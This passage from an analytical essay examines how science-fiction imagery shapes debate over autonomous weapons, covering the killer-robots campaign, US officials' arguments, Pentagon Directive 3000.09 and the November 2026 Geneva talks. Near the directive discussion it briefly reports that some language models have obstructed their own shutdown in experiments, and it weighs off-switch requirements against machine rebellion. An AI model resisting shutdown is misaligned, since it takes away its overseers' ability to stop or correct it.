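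Carpenter's earlier history of the campaign, *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014), suggests that the films held it back at first. Journalists were comparing military robots to the Terminator and the Cylons by 2007, six years before the campaign began. When a group of worried scientists and philosophers asked disarmament organisations for help, the organisations refused because they thought people would dismiss the subject as science fiction.

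When the organisations did take up the issue, they adopted the phrase "killer robots", which ordinary people could understand. Marc Garlasco, a veteran campaigner, compared this to a *Game of Thrones* character's advice to wear an insult as armour. He thought it best to mention science fiction, then move on to real weapons. The campaigners borrowed little else from science fiction. Their mascot was a friendly unarmed robot called David Wreckham, and their reports for governments used legal terms such as "proportionality".

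When the UN held its first meeting of experts on these weapons, in May 2014, the Wall Street Journal illustrated its story with a still from *RoboCop*, Reuters chose *The Terminator*, and a few other outlets used Cylons. In the meeting itself, Carpenter heard no campaigner mention either film. The speakers who brought up science fiction were defenders of the weapons, who wanted to portray the campaign as hype. One expert, who promised to be objective, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2*.

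In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, Carpenter attributes most of the science-fiction framing to the media and independent bloggers. Carpenter also suggests a milder use for it in meetings, where a silly comparison can make an argument less tense and remind opponents that they belong to the same small group of specialists.

Carpenter's observations in the meeting are stronger evidence than the interviews, since campaigners have a reason to present themselves as sober. They also avoided science fiction somewhat less than they suggested. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, told Carpenter that its first press release had ruled out the Terminator as a subject. But Carpenter's 2016 reference list includes two articles that Wareham published in 2014, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" on the campaign's website and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" on Human Rights Watch's, so newspaper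 editors can't have chosen the titles.

### Skynet in official speech

In *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* (2020), Christopher Ford, an American assistant secretary of state, still accused the activists of building their public message around Skynet to cut debate short. Yet the passages he quotes from the campaign are about compassion, proportionality and responsibility for mistakes, and none mentions a film. Ford himself brings up Skynet repeatedly, partly to make existing weapons look tame. For example, he points out that ships have for decades had guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, without any slide towards Skynet.

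Ford has better arguments that don't depend on films. One is that control at the moment of firing may matter less because people can exercise judgement when they design a weapon and decide where to use it. This is true, but that earlier judgement can be bad, as it was when people wrote the criteria that made a Patriot battery classify a descending British Tornado as a missile. Ford also argues that testing could settle whether machines make worse decisions than soldiers. Testing could help, but the Patriot's record shows how much depends on whether the tests include the situation that later goes wrong.

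Defence officials have also used the films to raise alarm. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* (Reynolds, 2023) recounts how General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the American military, discussed a "Terminator conundrum" in 2016. Selva asked what would happen when an artificially intelligent machine could kill, and how anyone would know "what is in [its] mind". Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors built Terminators that made decisions faster, even if those decisions were bad.

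Selva asked about a machine whose aims its owners can't determine, which is close to the premise of rebellion. That worry is a reason to wait until engineers understand the machine. Work worried about Terminators that are completely loyal to the enemy and dangerous because they are fast, which is a reason to hurry. Reynolds is mainly concerned about this second danger, because no side wants to be the one without such weapons.

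The papers that the United States submitted to the UN talks between 2014 and 2022 presented autonomous weapons as a way to keep people from harm, carry out the decisions of human commanders and use force with superhuman accuracy. Researchers who compared these papers with the first two *Terminator* films found echoes of the second film's reprogrammed Terminator, which does all of this while protecting John Connor. They concluded that the films can serve opponents of regulation as well as its supporters.

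The resemblance doesn't show that the films influenced anyone at the State Department, since makers of guided bombs also promise accuracy and obedience, and would have done so without Cameron's films. But it does suggest that the films can also help the case for the weapons. When Carpenter made a similar point on the blog Duck of Minerva, a reader replied that some of the good robots on screen are good only because they kill bad ones, so audiences still have plenty of reasons to fear robots.

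The protector in *Terminator 2* is also an insecure weapon. It guards John because his side captured and reprogrammed it, and it would obey anyone who reprogrammed it again, with the same accuracy.

### A film made for diplomats

*Slaughterbots* (2017), the best-known fiction written for the UN talks, is a short film in which no robots rebel. The Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, made it with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Campaigners showed it to diplomats in Geneva in November that year.

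The film opens with a product launch, where an executive demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries a small explosive charge, using it to attack a dummy. Fictional news reports then show that somebody has used such drones to kill politicians at the US Capitol, and later students who had shared a political video online. At the end, Russell appears and argues that the technology needed for such weapons already exists.

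These drones do exactly what the people who launched them want. Nobody has hacked them, their orders aren't ambiguous, and unlike Faro's robots in *Horizon Zero Dawn*, they have no fault for engineers to repair. The film is closest to the stories about capture, because unknown attackers get weapons that were sold for use against "bad guys", though they could equally have bought them. Diplomats watching it had to think about who could get such drones and whom those people might target.

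Paul Scharre, the former Army Ranger, objected at the time that the plot needs several unlikely things to be true. Governments would have to mass-produce such drones, fail to keep them from terrorists and have no effective defence.

The doubt about mass production now looks wrong, because both sides in Ukraine use small attack drones in huge numbers, though most of these still need a pilot. Scharre's point about defences is better supported, since jamming stops many piloted drones. But jamming wouldn't stop the drones in the film, so a city would need physical defences such as nets or guns.

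### Stories that armies order

Armies also pay for fiction about future wars. In 2005, the Canadian army published *Crisis in Zefra*, a short novel it had commissioned from the science-fiction writer Karl Schroeder, about peacekeepers in an imaginary African city. The US Marine Corps published a collection, *Science Fiction Futures*, in 2016. After *Ghost Fleet*, Singer and Cole turned this into a line of work they call "useful fiction", and wrote *Stories from Tomorrow* (2023) for the British defence ministry's research laboratory.

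The French defence ministry went furthest in using fiction. In 2019 it announced the Red Team, a group of novelists, screenwriters and illustrators who would invent threats that France might face between 2030 and 2060. (In military exercises, the red team plays the enemy.) They worked with scientists and officers for several years. The ministry published some of their scenarios and kept others secret.

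The published scenarios cover much more than robots, and two of them don't depend on a machine with its own aims. One is about a nation of pirates that threatens the French spaceport in Guiana. In the other, people live inside digital bubbles that show each group its own version of reality, so soldiers who come to help in an emergency can't count on people seeing the same danger.

A scenario like this can be useful without coming true, for example if an officer reads it and realises that the army has no way of reaching people who believe a false picture of events. Reynolds accepts that fictional scenarios can help analysts imagine new worlds. Outsiders can't easily judge how often this happens, because the scenarios and whatever the ministry did about them are secret.

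An army that commissions a story also shapes it, because it wants to know how to win or survive the war described. Its writers therefore have less reason to ask whether it should own the weapons at all. Čapek's play, in which the directors keep selling robot soldiers because governments keep ordering them, would suit such a commission poorly.

### How the premises compare with the American rules

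The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, sets out the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons and covers several of the dangers in the stories. This text may change, because Just Security reported in July 2026 that the White House had ordered a review and update within 90 days.

| Premise | What the 2023 text requires |
|---|---|
| Capture and reprogramming | Protection against tampering and cyber attack; AI that can withstand spoofing |
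| Orders followed too far | Attacks that stay within the time and area commanders intended, or else stop or go back to the operator |
| Coordination without command | Realistic testing, and monitoring for changes that call for new tests |
| Rebellion | The ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour |

The Department of Defense's policy requires protection against tampering to match the harm that could follow if "unauthorized parties" interfered with the weapon. The earlier version referred to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The newer wording covers more of what happens in Ukraine. Spoofing that sends a drone into a river is interference, even though nobody has taken control of the drone.

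The requirement about time and area addresses Sheckley's watchbirds, whose mission had no limits. A weapon that can't finish its attack within the limits must end it or get further input from its operator. A drone with no antenna, like the one that struck Zaporizhzhia, can't get that input, so its designers would have to make it end the attack by itself. The limits don't help if the order is bad from the start, because a sentry gun can shoot a returning patrol within the permitted area and time.

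Other clauses address confusion between operators and machines. The controls must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will perform, and trained operators must have clear procedures for turning functions on and off. According to Hawley, this kind of confusion led to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003.

The deactivation requirement would apply to a rebellion like Skynet's, which would count as unintended behaviour whether it came from a new aim or a software fault. But an off switch can fail, as the M-5 computer's does in *Star Trek*. The requirement doesn't specify how to test a system that might obstruct its own shutdown, as some language models have done in experiments. This omission would matter more if an army put such a model in charge of its weapons.

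Dick's underground factories would break the Pentagon's approval rules. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. A weapon needs a new review if its software or intended targets change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. This will be awkward for the Pentagon's Swarm Forge programme, which is seeking software that keeps learning during a mission. Officials would have to approve everything the swarm might learn, or find out afterwards that it had gone beyond what they approved.

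The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms or autonomous cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't cover the Entity in *Mission: Impossible*, which began as a cyberweapon. Just Security points out that it is also unclear how the definitions would apply to AI agents that plan operations and advise commanders but don't fire anything.

Another gap concerns the target groups an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical drone swarm launched at a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks nearby, and whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible if they do so and attack the wrong vehicles.

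The directive's central standard is looser still. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but "appropriate" has no agreed definition. The United States told the UN in 2016 that the right level depends on the circumstances. Human Rights Watch considers the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The directive is also one department's policy and does not bind other countries.

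### What the UN conference decided in November 2026

Governments have been discussing an international agreement on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. In November 2026 they met in Geneva for a review conference that could have started negotiations on a protocol for autonomous weapons.

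Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for binding rules, according to Jurist. The campaign against killer robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, though being open to negotiation commits a government to very little. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing law of war covers these weapons. *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (Foulkes, 2026) also lists Israel among the countries resisting binding rules.

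*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording of a draft weakened over a week. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, the key words all had alternatives beside them. On Friday the draft called for a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain.

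At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold clearly wants a treaty, but Jurist reports the same outcome and names the same two main opponents.

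A group of government experts has 2027 and 2028 to work on the instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". The new task does go further than the experts' previous one, which was only to formulate elements of an instrument. But Russia or the United States can still block the result, and neither made any concession in Geneva that would make blocking it harder.

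Governments at the conference disagreed about whether the law of war, written for human decisions, is enough when software picks the target. None of the reported positions depends on machines rebelling. The disagreement is closest to the stories in which machines follow orders too far. A treaty could prevent some such orders by limiting the targets and places a weapon may be set to attack.

Rules that also deal with capture would be harder to write. A treaty that required an operator to be able to stop every weapon in flight would also require a link that an enemy could attack. Armies at war would then have a military reason to break the rule, as well as the usual temptation to ignore it.

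### Do the films distract people from present harms?

Reynolds mainly objects that talk of Terminators hides the more ordinary ways armies use AI. Software already sorts intelligence, helps choose targets and supports command decisions, and it can contribute to deaths without controlling a weapon. Just Security makes a similar point about the war in Iran, where AI is automating or advising on steps before and after somebody aims and fires. Reynolds quotes the AI ethicist Giada Pistilli, who thinks a focus on science-fiction dangers sustains a collective panic while people neglect the actual risks.

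The films' defenders reply that people need something to picture. *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* cites *Blade Runner*, which people use to ask what makes someone human. Few voters will read a weapons directive, and a diplomat can explain a runaway machine in one sentence by naming a film. Garlasco's advice to mention science fiction and move on assumes that listeners are already thinking about it.

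There is little evidence that the films either frighten the public or educate it. In the surveys, a reminder of the films hardly changed most people's answers. The best evidence of harm is Carpenter's account of the disarmament organisations that at first refused to help the scientists. They delayed because they worried about how others would react to the imagery, but they later built a campaign that governments took seriously.

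How much fiction distracts people probably depends on which story they have in mind. Nearly any real weapon looks harmless beside Skynet, and Ford uses that comparison to defend automatic guns. An official can truthfully promise never to build Skynet and still buy a drone with a badly chosen target list. *Slaughterbots* is much harder to dismiss in this way, because its drones have no wishes and the danger comes from the people using them.

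Even *Slaughterbots* leaves out the software that worries Reynolds, which recommends targets for a person to approve. Liu's "In the Loop" comes closer because its decisive act is a programmer at a desk weakening a rule that protected children, though newspapers would find that scene hard to illustrate.
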